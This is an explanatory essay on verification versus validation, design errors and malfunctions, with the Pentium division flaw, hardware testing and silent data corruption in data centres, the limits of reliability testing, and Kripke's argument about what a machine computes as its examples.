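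Most devices have several descriptions, each more detailed than the last. Floridi and colleagues illustrate this with a screwdriver, which is specified to turn screws. The designer chooses a movement that will do this (rotation), then a shape that fits the screw, then materials that can stand the strain. Something can go wrong at every stage. Hitting a screw doesn't turn it, the wrong tip won't fit its head, and a glass screwdriver would break. Whoever carries out one stage treats the result of the previous stage as the specification, so a worker can follow a flawed drawing perfectly and produce a useless screwdriver.

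For this reason, engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a thing meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was right for what people need. Suppose a hospital orders a door 80 centimetres wide, and the carpenter delivers one of exactly that width. The door passes verification. But the hospital's beds are 90 centimetres wide, so the door fails validation, and measuring it against the order could not have revealed the problem.

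Validation is usually the harder of the two because its standard may not be written down. The hospital could have written a fuller specification that mentioned the beds, but someone would still have had to check whether it covered everything the hospital needed. At some point people have to try out the artefact or ask those who will use it.

### The Pentium division error

In 1994, a mistake in Intel's Pentium processor became headline news. The case illustrates these distinctions unusually clearly because everyone agreed on the right answers. A division has a correct quotient regardless of what any company intends, and IEEE 754, an industry standard from 1985, required the results of basic arithmetic to be accurate to the last digit the format could hold.

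The Pentium used a fast form of long division. At each step, the chip took the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far, and looked up the next digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 cells. It worked in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. A negative digit could correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large. In ordinary decimals, for example, if the answer is 29 but the tens digit has been written as 3, a units digit of −1 corrects it, since 30 − 1 = 29. The table therefore needed to be only roughly right. However, five cells that should have held 2 held 0, an error too large for later digits to correct.

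The worst known case is the division of 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, gives the correct quotient as 1.333820449 and the flawed chip's as 1.333739069, to nine decimal places. They differ from the fifth digit. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should leave zero, but on a flawed Pentium it left 256.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, had found the error while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. His Pentium's total differed from an older computer's, and he traced the difference to a single number, 824,633,702,441, whose reciprocal the Pentium got wrong. He first suspected his own program, then the compiler (the program that translated his code into machine instructions), which did have faults. But he reproduced the error in another programming language and in a spreadsheet. He also found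 it on a colleague's Pentium with a different motherboard, and on a third Pentium on display in an office supply shop. An older processor with the same kind of connecting circuits gave the right answer. Since three separately made Pentiums shared the error, damage to his own chip was very unlikely to be the cause.

He also had a second calculation to check against, which carried the reciprocals to many more decimal places. It was slightly wrong too, because its code used the Pentium's divider for a small part of the work. Though he was a careful mathematician, he had not noticed that it relied on the chip he was checking.

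Intel estimated that the flaw would affect about one in 8.77 billion random divisions, and that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, thought errors would be much more frequent and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Both estimates depended on assumptions about which numbers people divide. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) took whole numbers below 100, subtracted one millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Rounding often produces numbers slightly below a whole number in real calculations. Edelman (1997) thought it might not be feasible to evaluate the risk to users.

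Whether a particular Pentium was faulty depends on the standard it is compared with. Each chip matched the layout that Intel's factories followed, so the individual chips were not malfunctioning. The layout itself did not meet the requirements of division, and every correctly built chip inherited the defect, which makes it a design error. Intel's *60- and 66-MHz Pentium® Processor Specification Update* (1997) likewise lists the flaw among the "errata". Intel defines these as design defects or errors, and engineers must assume that they are present in every chip of the affected version.

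Suppose Intel has corrected the design, but dust in the factory damages one of the new chips so that the same five cells read 0. This chip would give the same wrong quotients as the old ones but, unlike them, it would be malfunctioning. Dividing numbers on it would never reveal this difference, but comparing it with other chips would.

It is less clear where in the design the mistake arose. Intel blamed a script that left out five entries when copying the table into the circuit. Shirriff worked out the table's contents by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope, and found 16 entries missing, 11 of which have no effect. The gaps follow a straight boundary, which he thinks a copying error would not produce. The chip speeds up its additions in a way that can make it look one cell too low in the table, so the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between the table's regions.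 He concludes that they mistakenly lowered the top boundary as well. Pratt had raised this possibility in 1995.

On either explanation the chips had a design error, but different checks would have caught it. If Intel is right, someone could have found the gaps by comparing the circuit with the intended table, but if Shirriff is right, the circuit matched that table and only a comparison with the mathematics of division would have revealed the error. At the time, the programmer Mike Schmit told Dr. Dobb's magazine that this "wasn't a conceptual design error" and that his confidence in Intel's engineers was unchanged. His view was reasonable if a script had lost some data, but less so if the engineers had misunderstood the boundaries.

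Pratt also explains why ordinary testing could easily miss such a mistake. A thorough tester tries to exercise every part of a device that can come into use. Much of the table was blank because division never reaches those cells, and a tester who believed that the five missing cells were among them would have had no reason to test them. Randomly chosen divisions would have been more likely to reveal the mistake, but only one in several billion produced an error, so a very large number of trials would have been needed.

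Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could persuade its engineers that they needed the accuracy. In effect, the company argued that the chip passed validation even though it had failed verification. The argument had some merit, since Nicely largely agreed that the flaw would not harm most users, and Shirriff doubts that anyone except Nicely noticed it in actual use. But customers had bought a processor that was supposed to divide correctly, and they could see that it did not, because the same two numbers produced the same wrong answer every time. Intel gave in and replaced the chips at a cost of 475 million dollars.

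### Can software malfunction?

A processor can leave the factory with a design error and later develop a crack. Software doesn't crack or wear out, so some philosophers have argued that it cannot malfunction.

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunctions into two kinds. A thing *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect, as when an old windscreen wiper leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their example is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. Exhaust fumes do not count as a misfunction of a petrol car, because the car cannot run without producing them.

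They also distinguish a type from its tokens. A word processor is a type of software, and the copy installed on a particular computer is a token. Their argument that software cannot dysfunction then runs as follows:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect of tokens of its type.
2. What a copy of a program is supposed to do depends on its type, that is, on the algorithm as the programmers actually wrote it.
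3. All copies contain the same instructions. If one of them behaves differently, the cause is the hardware, such as a scratched disc, or another program, such as a faulty compiler, to which the same argument applies.
4. No copy is therefore less reliable or effective than the others, so no copy dysfunctions.
5. If every copy does the wrong thing, the mistake is in the design and the designer is responsible. The type has not dysfunctioned either.

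A similar argument shows that a single copy of a program cannot misfunction, because every copy has the same side effect and there is no normal copy to compare it with. In 2008, every copy of an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start.

A type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with another type that does the same job. Floridi and colleagues imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user switches to a language written from right to left and indents the text. If a rival word processor lets the user do both without restarting, this version of Word is misfunctioning. They call this a loose sense of the term because the problem still comes from a mistake in the design or the specification.

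The second premise is open to question. They consider a program that was meant to multiply two numbers but adds them because the programmer typed the wrong symbol. They hold that a copy of this program works, because one should judge it as an adding program. This makes the code its own standard, so no program could fail to do what it is supposed to do. Elsewhere in the paper they treat the specification as part of the standard of correctness, and by that standard the program is wrong. The engineer and philosopher de Haas (2026) argues that a program's function is the effect its designer intended it to have, which would also make this program wrong.

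However, the program's failure to meet its specification does not show that it malfunctions. Floridi and colleagues can agree that the program gives wrong answers but call the fault a design error, because the programmer made the mistake and every copy has it. They would say the same of the Pentium. If every camera of a certain model failed to take pictures, they write, the model would be badly designed, but the individual cameras would not be dysfunctioning. The supposed difference between software and hardware therefore rests on the third premise, which allows copies of a program to differ only when some other component is at fault.

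De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, argue that this premise rests on two false assumptions. The first, complete control, is that programmers determine everything the machine will do. The second, self-containedness, is that a program is a single unit that carries all its instructions with it. They argue that programmers lack complete control because modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it. They also argue that software is not self-contained, because many people and many other programs are involved in producing and running it. As a result, a program's performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

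The objection to complete control seems to apply mainly to blame. A fault that nobody could have found may still be a fault in the design, just as a bridge may have a flaw that no engineer of its time could have recognised. But the objection does weaken the conclusion that the designer is always responsible. In a short summary of the paper, de Haas adds that the question of who could have anticipated a failure often has no single clear answer.

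The objection to self-containedness weakens the third premise more. Suppose two phones have identical copies of a calendar program, which takes the dates of clock changes from a file that the phone's operating system supplies. A government then moves the date the clocks go back. Only one phone has received the new file, so the other shows every appointment an hour late. Its hardware is sound, the calendar's designers did nothing wrong by relying on the file, and the old file was correct when its makers wrote it.

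Floridi and colleagues could answer that the calendar works but its surroundings are out of date, like a working toaster supplied with half the voltage it needs. If so, the case still refutes the claim that every software failure comes from hardware or design, but it doesn't show that the calendar itself malfunctioned. That depends on whether the file is part of the calendar or part of its surroundings. A toaster's casing marks its boundary, but a program that relies heavily on other programs has no obvious boundary, and its programmers may disagree about where it ends.

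## How computer hardware is tested, and what the tests miss

A factory makes millions of chips from one layout, and some of them can malfunction because a speck of dust or a thin patch of metal breaks a wire or joins it to its neighbour. The maker has to find the faulty chips before selling them, and can usually spend only a few minutes testing each chip.

Engineers test a circuit by listing the ways it might be broken and looking for a small set of inputs that would reveal each fault. They cannot try every possible input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than ten billion trillion years.

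### A circuit with three inputs

The commonest list is the stuck-at fault model. It assumes that a broken circuit has one line (a wire carrying a one or a zero) that stays at the same value whatever the rest of the circuit does. Take a small circuit with inputs a, b and c and output y:

y = (a AND b) OR c

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The circuit has five lines: the three inputs, the line d from the AND gate to the OR gate, and the output. Each line can be stuck at 0 or 1, so there are ten possible single stuck-at faults.

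A test detects a stuck line only if its input would give that line the opposite value in a sound circuit, and the difference reaches the output. To find out whether a is stuck at 0, the tester sets a to 1. She must also set b to 1, because otherwise the AND gate would give 0 regardless of a, and c to 0, because otherwise the output would be 1 regardless of a. A sound circuit then outputs 1, and one in which a is stuck at 0 outputs 0. The same input reveals several other faults, and four inputs are enough to detect all ten.

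| Input (a, b, c) | Correct output | Faults that would change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | a, b, d or y stuck at 0 |
| 010 | 0 | a, c, d or y stuck at 1 |
| 100 | 0 | b, c, d or y stuck at 1 |
| 001 | 1 | c or y stuck at 0 |

Coverage is the share of the faults in the fault model that a set of tests detects, so these four tests have 100 per cent coverage. Some textbook definitions, such as the one in MCADCafe's *14.4 Fault Simulation*, leave out faults that no input could reveal.

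Suppose the circuit has an exclusive-or gate where the OR gate should be. An exclusive-or gate gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, so it differs from an OR gate only when both inputs are 1. In this circuit that happens only at 111, where the output should be 1 but is 0. None of the four tests uses 111, so the circuit passes them all. The figure of 100 per cent is still accurate, but it measures only how many of the ten listed faults the tests detect, and the wrong gate was not on the list.

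The tester could try all eight combinations of three inputs, but with 2^128 combinations she has to rely on her list. Chips with the Pentium's division error could have passed every stuck-at test, because testers derive the expected outputs from the circuit design, which was itself wrong.

### How many bad chips get through

A formula that Williams and Brown published in 1981 connects coverage with the quality of the chips a factory sells:

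share of defective parts shipped = 1 − Y^(1−T)

Here Y is the yield, the share of chips made that have no fault, and T is the coverage. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each occurring independently with the same probability p. A chip is good if it has none of them, so Y = (1−p)^n. The tests detect Tn of these faults, and a chip passes if it has none of those, which has probability (1−p)^(Tn), or Y^T. The good share of the chips that pass is then Y/Y^T, or Y^(1−T), and the defective share is 1 − Y^(1−T).

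If 80 per cent of chips are good and nobody tests them, 20 per cent of those sold are defective. Tests with 95 per cent coverage, meaning that they detect 95 per cent of possible faults, cut this to about 1.1 per cent, and 99 per cent coverage cuts it to 0.22 per cent. Getting down to 100 defective chips per million would take 99.955 per cent coverage. The defect rate also depends on the yield, which is the share of chips that are good before testing. If only half are good, tests with 99 per cent coverage leave about 0.69 per cent of the chips sold defective, three times the rate at 80 per cent yield. Passing the same tests is therefore weaker evidence that a chip is good when the factory's yield is lower.

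The formula assumes that faults occur independently, which is not quite right. Tahoori (2019), in *Testing Digital Systems I*, compares its predictions with results from a real batch of chips, about 65 per cent of which were good. At 96.6 per cent coverage the formula predicts 14,454 defective chips per million, but the experimenters found 8,471. One likely reason is that a single speck of dust often disturbs several lines, so the tests have several chances to detect the damage.

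A more serious assumption is that the fault model includes everything that can go wrong. For the circuit with the exclusive-or gate, T is 1, so the formula predicts that no defective parts will be sold. Agrawal, Agrawal and Seth pointed out in 1981 that stuck-at faults are only a sample of all possible faults, and that their coverage is therefore a "figure of merit" for a test. The sample has been useful, since chips that pass tests with high stuck-at coverage tend to work. According to MCADCafe's textbook, such results are a good justification for the model, and the only one. It adds, "We are not quite sure why this model works so well".

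Factory testing of chips may be working less well than it used to. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres turn out to have manufacturing defects after passing the maker's tests. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. Some of the defective chips worked when they left the factory and deteriorated within weeks or months, so more thorough factory testing would not have caught all of them.

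### Getting at the inside of a chip

In the three-input circuit, the tester could control the hidden line d through a and b, and observe it through y. A line among billions of transistors is much harder to control or observe from the chip's external pins. Designers therefore add wiring that joins the chip's internal storage cells into long chains during a test. The tester feeds values into a chain, lets the circuit run for one step, and reads the results out again. This method, called scan testing, in effect breaks one enormous circuit into many small ones, but designers must plan for it before the chip is made.

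Built-in self-test puts the tester on the chip too. A small extra circuit generates patterns of ones and zeros and applies them to the rest of the chip. Storing the correct response to every pattern would take too much memory, so the circuit compresses all the responses into a short number called a signature and compares it with the signature of a fault-free chip. The test needs no outside equipment and can run whenever the computer starts.

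Compressing the responses can make the test miss errors, because different errors can cancel out. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) gives a simple example from a related technique, which checks a table of numbers by its row and column totals. Suppose one number is 5 too high and the number to its right is 5 too low, while the two numbers below them are 5 too low and 5 too high, respectively. Every row and column still has the right total. Giving each position a different weight in the sums reveals this particular pattern. Self-test is also limited because its extra circuit comes from the same factory as the rest of the chip and may itself be faulty.

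### Six conditions for an informative pass

A pass is informative if a faulty device would probably have failed. The circuit with the exclusive-or gate was certain to pass its four tests, so its passing them was no evidence that it had the right gate. For hardware, six conditions make a pass informative:

1. There is an independent specification. If the tester had copied her standard from the circuit with the exclusive-or gate, an output of 0 at 111 would have counted as correct.
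2. The reference answers come from elsewhere. Their source must not share the device's faults, as Thomas Nicely's second calculation did by using the Pentium's divider.
3. There is a fault model. Without some idea of what might be wrong, the tester cannot choose a few thousand inputs out of 2^128, or say which faults a pass makes unlikely.
4. The tester has access to the inputs and to points inside. She must be able to provoke a fault and to observe its effect, which for most lines in a chip requires something like scan testing.
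5. There are interchangeable copies. Testing other chips from the same layout helps to show whether a failure is a malfunction or a design error.
6. The device behaves in the same way in the test as in use. A test is a sample of the device's behaviour. A chip that goes wrong only when it is hot will pass in a cool room and then fail in a crowded cabinet.

A specification is different from a set of reference answers, and a tester can have one without the other. Anyone who has learnt long multiplication knows what a multiplying circuit must do, but few people know the product of two particular 20-digit numbers. Comparing copies of a chip is no substitute for a specification. It can show that one chip differs from the rest, but a thousand Pentiums with the same division flaw would all have given the same wrong quotient.

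Not every test needs all six conditions. A tester who tries all eight input combinations of the small circuit needs no fault model and no access to line d, as long as the output depends only on the present inputs. Large devices rarely allow such shortcuts. Engineers design processors so that the six conditions hold, and they specify in advance what every instruction must do, but some processors still pass their tests and then compute wrongly for months.

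### Processors that pass and still go wrong

A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program by itself. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls a core "mercurial" if it develops occasional errors that the manufacturing tests did not detect. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. A mercurial core often keeps running, and the only symptom is a wrong result, which engineers call silent data corruption. Most programmers assume instead that a broken computer will stop or crash.

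One of Google's processor cores made a consistent error in encryption, the scrambling of text so that only someone with the key can read it. The core made a matching error when decrypting, so it could recover messages it had encrypted itself, but any other machine decrypted them to gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted messages only on that core would therefore have missed the fault.

Testers often check a processor by encrypting data and then decrypting it. They don't need a separate reference answer, because the result should match the original data. But the test relies on the core's decryption to check its encryption, and this core was faulty in both.

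Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced another case after finding rows missing from a database. A program calculated the size of each compressed file before unpacking it, and skipped the file if the size was zero. For some files that were not empty, it wrongly calculated zero. The failures looked random while the work was spread over many machines. When the engineers ran it on one machine, and then as a single sequence of steps, it failed every time for certain numbers on core 59.

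Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes a processor core that miscalculated some powers of 1.1. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, which is 156, the core returned 0. For the power 52 it correctly returned 142, but for the power 107 it returned 32,809 instead of 26,854. The engineers knew exactly what the core was supposed to do, could have gotten reference answers from any other computer, and had plenty of copies of the processor. But before the failure, they had no reason to test the 53rd power of 1.1. After they added this calculation to their tests, more machines failed it.

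Because such defects are rare and hard to predict, large companies now keep testing their machines after installing them. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) report running a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines. Meta later compared two kinds of test. One lasts minutes and runs whenever a machine is out of service for maintenance, about once every 180 days. The other lasts a fraction of a second and runs alongside the machines' ordinary work, about 2.5 billion times a month across the fleet. Both kinds found about 70 per cent of the faults, but the short tests found them within 15 days, while the long tests took six months. Only the long tests found another 23 per cent, and only the short tests found the remaining 7 per cent.

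These percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of the faults that Meta found. Nobody knows how many faulty cores passed both kinds of test. In *ParaVerser*, Liao, Ainsworth and colleagues cite the long tests as detecting 93 per cent of permanent faults, which is true only if the two kinds of test together found every such fault.

Google's figures show why it matters to test a machine under the conditions in which people use it. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. Across 11 types of machine and four generations, the rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million and did not clearly improve. Among processors that Google already knew to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. A factory test lasting a few minutes is unlikely to catch such a chip unless it happens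 to recreate the conditions that trigger the errors.

Google tested one widely used type of machine for a few days before putting it to work, but these tests found only 12 per cent of the defective ones. Later tests found 29 per cent. Almost half were found through suspicious events in the machines' records, and the last 10 per cent through checks that programmers had built into important services. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, choosing those from which it expects to learn most. The makers could not reproduce the problem in 36 per cent of these cases. One reason is that they often cannot run the customer's full programs, so they repeat their own tests, which the chip has already passed. Mitra and colleagues add that some of these chips may have had a design error and some may have been sound chips sent in with a faulty neighbour.

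### Looking for a second answer

The programs that best reveal these defects are often the ones people use every day, but they are hard to use as tests because nobody has a list of their correct intermediate results. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) finds that earlier tests obtained reference answers in three ways. Some reversed a calculation, as with encryption and decryption. Some ran the calculation on two cores and compared the results. Others compared the result with one stored from a machine that the testers presumed to be healthy.

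Google's SiliFuzz tool generates very short programs, about 500,000 at the time of the paper, and runs each on every type of processor that Google supports (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, *SiliFuzz*, 2021). It keeps only the programs that end in the same state on all of them, and stores that state as the expected result. It then runs the programs on individual cores and looks for differences from the stored results. To rule out passing disturbances, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a sound chip, the engineers call a machine defective only if the same problem recurs on the same core over several days. About 45 per cent of the defective machines it found had escaped all of Google's other tests.

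SiliFuzz takes its expected results from what processors actually do, so in effect it compares each chip with other processors instead of a specification. This suits its main purpose, finding individual defective chips, but is much less suited to finding design errors. If every type of processor had the same design error, SiliFuzz would store the wrong result as the expected one. If only one type had it, the results would differ between types, and SiliFuzz would drop the program that exposed the error from its collection.

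ITHICA, the tool that Vavelidou and colleagues built, doesn't use stored results. It repeats individual instructions in an ordinary program and compares the two outputs. This can expose a defective core because the most troublesome defects often don't cause the same mistake twice. How a core executes an instruction depends on what it has just been doing, which values are still on their way from memory, and its voltage and temperature.

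The researchers illustrate this with a simulated processor that has a single stuck-at fault, on the line that signals when a number is ready for use. Because the line is stuck at 1, the processor never waits for the number to arrive. It is instructed to fetch a number from memory, multiply it by another, and then repeat the multiplication. The first time, the number has not arrived, so the processor multiplies by zero. By the second time, the number has arrived and the product is correct. Comparing the two products reveals the fault, and the tester does not need to know which is correct.

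In a trial on more than 3,000 Google servers already suspected or known to be defective, ITHICA identified 100 as defective. It found 39 per cent more defective servers than checks on the final output of the same programs did. Only one of the defective servers analysed gave errors when it ran a single instruction repeatedly. The others gave errors only on longer sequences, in some cases a whole program. Google had picked out the servers beforehand, so the trial doesn't show how many more ITHICA would find than output checks among machines that nobody suspected. ITHICA also can't detect an error that a core makes every time, such as the Pentium's.

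Running the work on another core avoids some of this. Carmakers have long used pairs of cores that do everything in step and compare their outputs, but this roughly doubles the chip area and power, which is too expensive for a data centre. Liao and colleagues propose letting spare cores repeat the work of busy ones. In their models, a version that checks only when cores are free covers 94 to 99 per cent of instructions and slows the computer by about 1 per cent. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats only the operations that handle users' data, such as looking up an account. It caught 87 per cent of data corruptions with one core set aside for checking, and 96 per cent with four. It would miss a corruption if both cores made exactly the same mistake, though the researchers consider that unlikely.

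Liu and colleagues had deliberately injected these errors, imitating patterns from earlier studies. Researchers usually evaluate detectors this way because natural errors are too rare to wait for, but the result depends on how well the imitation matches real errors. A simple imitation is to flip one bit of a result. Serebryany and colleagues often found exactly one wrong bit in the defective processors they examined. However, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips were a minority in simulations of faults inside a graphics processor. A detector tuned to single-bit errors would perform better on the simple imitation than in such a processor.

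### What a clean record can show

If a device fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1−p)^n. When n is large and p is 3/n, this chance is about 5 per cent. A tester who has seen no failures in n runs can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, she can rule out a rate much above 3 in 1,000, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000.

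Very high reliability is almost impossible to demonstrate by testing. To show that a device fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it without a failure for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Running 10,000 interchangeable copies at once would still take about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA for systems such as aircraft controls. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single specimen would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, and one failure is too few for a trustworthy estimate. Testing is more practical for a system that people seldom use but can test quickly. If the system had to respond only once a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the first failure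 would take an average of 16 days of testing to appear. Flight controls respond ten times a second or more, so aircraft makers can't shorten their tests this way.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs in use. If the inputs are of a different kind, even a billion test runs without an error are little evidence of how reliable the hardware will be in use. This assumption is often the weakest part of the calculation, as it was when Intel and IBM disagreed about which numbers people divide.

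One way around the problem might be to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts. Three teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that at least two of the programs give. If each program is wrong on one in a million inputs, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion, a rate too low to measure directly.

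The errors are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers who have never met can find the same part of a problem difficult, or misread the same sentence in the specification. Testers can count shared errors in programs that fail fairly often, but not in programs reliable enough to fly an aircraft. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a tester who ran them for a century would probably never see a shared failure.

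Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower standard or give up trying to establish the higher one by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A mathematical proof that a design meets its specification can establish more than testing can, but it doesn't show that the specification is right or that a particular chip matches the design.

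Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is true of any program with more possible inputs than anyone can try, which includes almost every program in use. It is slightly too strong as a general rule, since eight tests would show that the three-input circuit has the right gate.

### Programs whose right answer nobody knows

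All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a failure. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs whose failures a tester cannot recognise. People often write a program because they have no other way of getting an answer. If a program predicts how a new bridge will move in a storm, the tester has no list of correct answers to check it against. In other cases, someone could work out the answer in principle, but it would take too long to be worthwhile.

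Nicely's calculation was partly of this kind. He could check a single reciprocal by multiplying it by the original number, but he had no published total to compare with their sum, and he noticed the error only because two computers gave different results. Weyuker recommends a second, separately written program as one substitute for a reference answer. Its value depends on whether it avoids the first program's mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that it will.

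A tester can also reject an answer that is plainly absurd. If the bridge program predicts that the roadway will swing by three kilometres, it is wrong, but a tester would not notice if it predicted 41 centimetres when the true figure was 47. For some problems, a tester can check mathematical relations between answers without knowing the correct answers beforehand. For example, the sine of an angle must equal the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, but a program that returned 0 for every angle would also pass this check.

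Weyuker also suggests testing a program on simple cases whose answers are known. An engineer can calculate by hand how a plain beam bends under one weight and compare her result with the bridge program's. If they match, she has some reason to trust the program. But it may handle every plain beam correctly and still be wrong about a bridge in a storm, which is the case she needs it for.

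## Whether a machine's behaviour can show what it is meant to compute

An engineer who cannot check a bridge program's answers still knows what question the program is meant to answer. A stranger would have to infer the question from the program's behaviour, which can fit more than one purpose. Suppose a supermarket till charges £1 for one tin of soup, £2 for two and so on up to £9 for nine, but also charges £9 for ten. The shop may be giving away the tenth tin, or the till may be faulty. A customer can't tell which from the receipts and has to ask the shop.

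The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that every computing machine is like this till. If he is right, anyone who thinks the brain is a computer has a serious problem, because there is nobody to ask what a brain is supposed to compute.

### Kripke's argument

Kripke first gave the argument about machines in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He described the book's main argument as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), but in lectures in 1984 he defended the machine argument as his own. Burgess and the philosopher Jeff Buechner have both published accounts of these lectures, Buechner's in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). Buechner acknowledged in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018) that his earlier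 account separates Kripke's views from his own only in direct quotations.

Kripke's target was functionalism, and especially the version that Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s. To carry a one, a mechanical adding machine turns a gear and an electronic one sends a pulse, but both are performing the same step of the same program. Functionalists of this kind hold that thinking, too, consists of steps in a program, which the brain performs with nerve cells. Kripke asked what makes a process in a machine or a brain count as multiplying, for example. His argument runs roughly as follows:

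1. No physical machine gives the product of every pair of numbers. Its memory is limited, and its parts sometimes slip and eventually wear out.
2. The answers that a machine actually gives therefore fit many functions besides multiplication.
3. It is natural to reply that the machine is multiplying because it would always give the product if it did not malfunction.
4. But a machine malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do. To pick out its malfunctions, one must already know which function it is supposed to compute.
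5. Appealing to what the machine would do without malfunctions therefore assumes the answer. The machine's physical behaviour does not settle which function it is computing.

Kripke spent much of the lecture on the limits of memory. A machine can add two numbers of any length by working from right to left, storing only whether it is carrying a one. To multiply them, it has to store more as the numbers get longer, so a machine with a fixed memory must fail at some length. Mathematicians often reason about Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that nobody can build.

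Burgess illustrates the second step with a function he calls "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below N, and zero otherwise. N is so large that nobody will ever try to multiply a number that size. Multiplication and nultiplication both give 182 for 13 and 14, and every answer a pocket calculator has ever given fits both functions equally well.

According to Buechner, it is circular to conclude that a calculator has broken down just because it returns zero for an enormous number. To recognise a breakdown, people must already know what function the machine computes, but they can work out that function only by disregarding the machine's breakdowns.

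### Malfunction as relative to a program

Burgess considers the point about malfunction the most important in the argument. On Kripke's view, "this machine is malfunctioning" is short for "this machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of program y", although it seems to describe the machine alone, as "this machine is hot" does. Similarly, a train that arrives at ten past nine is late if it was scheduled for nine and early if it was scheduled for twenty past, and nobody could find out which by examining the train.

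A calculator that returns zero for numbers above N is malfunctioning as a multiplier but working properly as a nultiplier. The reverse would be true if it returned the correct product. Burgess allows that once someone has specified the program, whether the machine is malfunctioning may be an ordinary physical fact. Engineers can then test for a malfunction, but physics does not determine which program they should test against.

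Burgess adds that one must decide how to read the machine's states. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only when both its input voltages are high. If high stands for one and low for zero, it is an AND gate. If the reading is reversed, its output is one whenever at least one input is one, so it is an OR gate.

Several readers commenting on Feser (2012), *Kripke contra computationalism*, pointed out that ordinary computers raise the same question in a less fanciful form. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. With eight bits the largest number is 255, and adding one to it typically gives zero. That is a mistake in ordinary addition but correct in an arithmetic where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and some programs are written to rely on it.

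Programmers look up what the operation is supposed to do. Burgess thinks this is why the problem usually goes unnoticed. People rarely deal with a computer that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky, and usually deal with one whose designers had a particular program in mind. Nobody designed the brain, or if a god did, Burgess does not know which program the god intended.

Kripke's book raises a similar doubt about what people mean by words such as "multiplying", so asking a person what he is computing may not settle the matter either. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Everything this person has said about "plus" so far also fits quus, so Kripke asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 plus 57. If this doubt is sound, it also applies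 to a designer's written specification, which consists of words. But it would then apply to all language, and engineers would be no worse off than anyone else who gives or follows instructions.

Buechner goes further in a 2018 paper and concludes that people may never know just what computers are. That conclusion seems too strong for machines with makers. The argument shows that an engineer needs information from outside the machine, but she normally has it. Buechner also raises a practical difficulty in a note. If a computer's users decide what it computes, it is unclear which users decide and how competent they have to be.

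### Looking inside the machine

Some of Feser's readers object that one could open the machine. If explorers found a calculator on another planet, they could trace its circuits and predict its answer to any problem, including ones it had never been given. A machine for nultiplying would need a part that checks whether a number has reached N. If the explorers found no such part, they would have good reason to call the calculator a multiplier.

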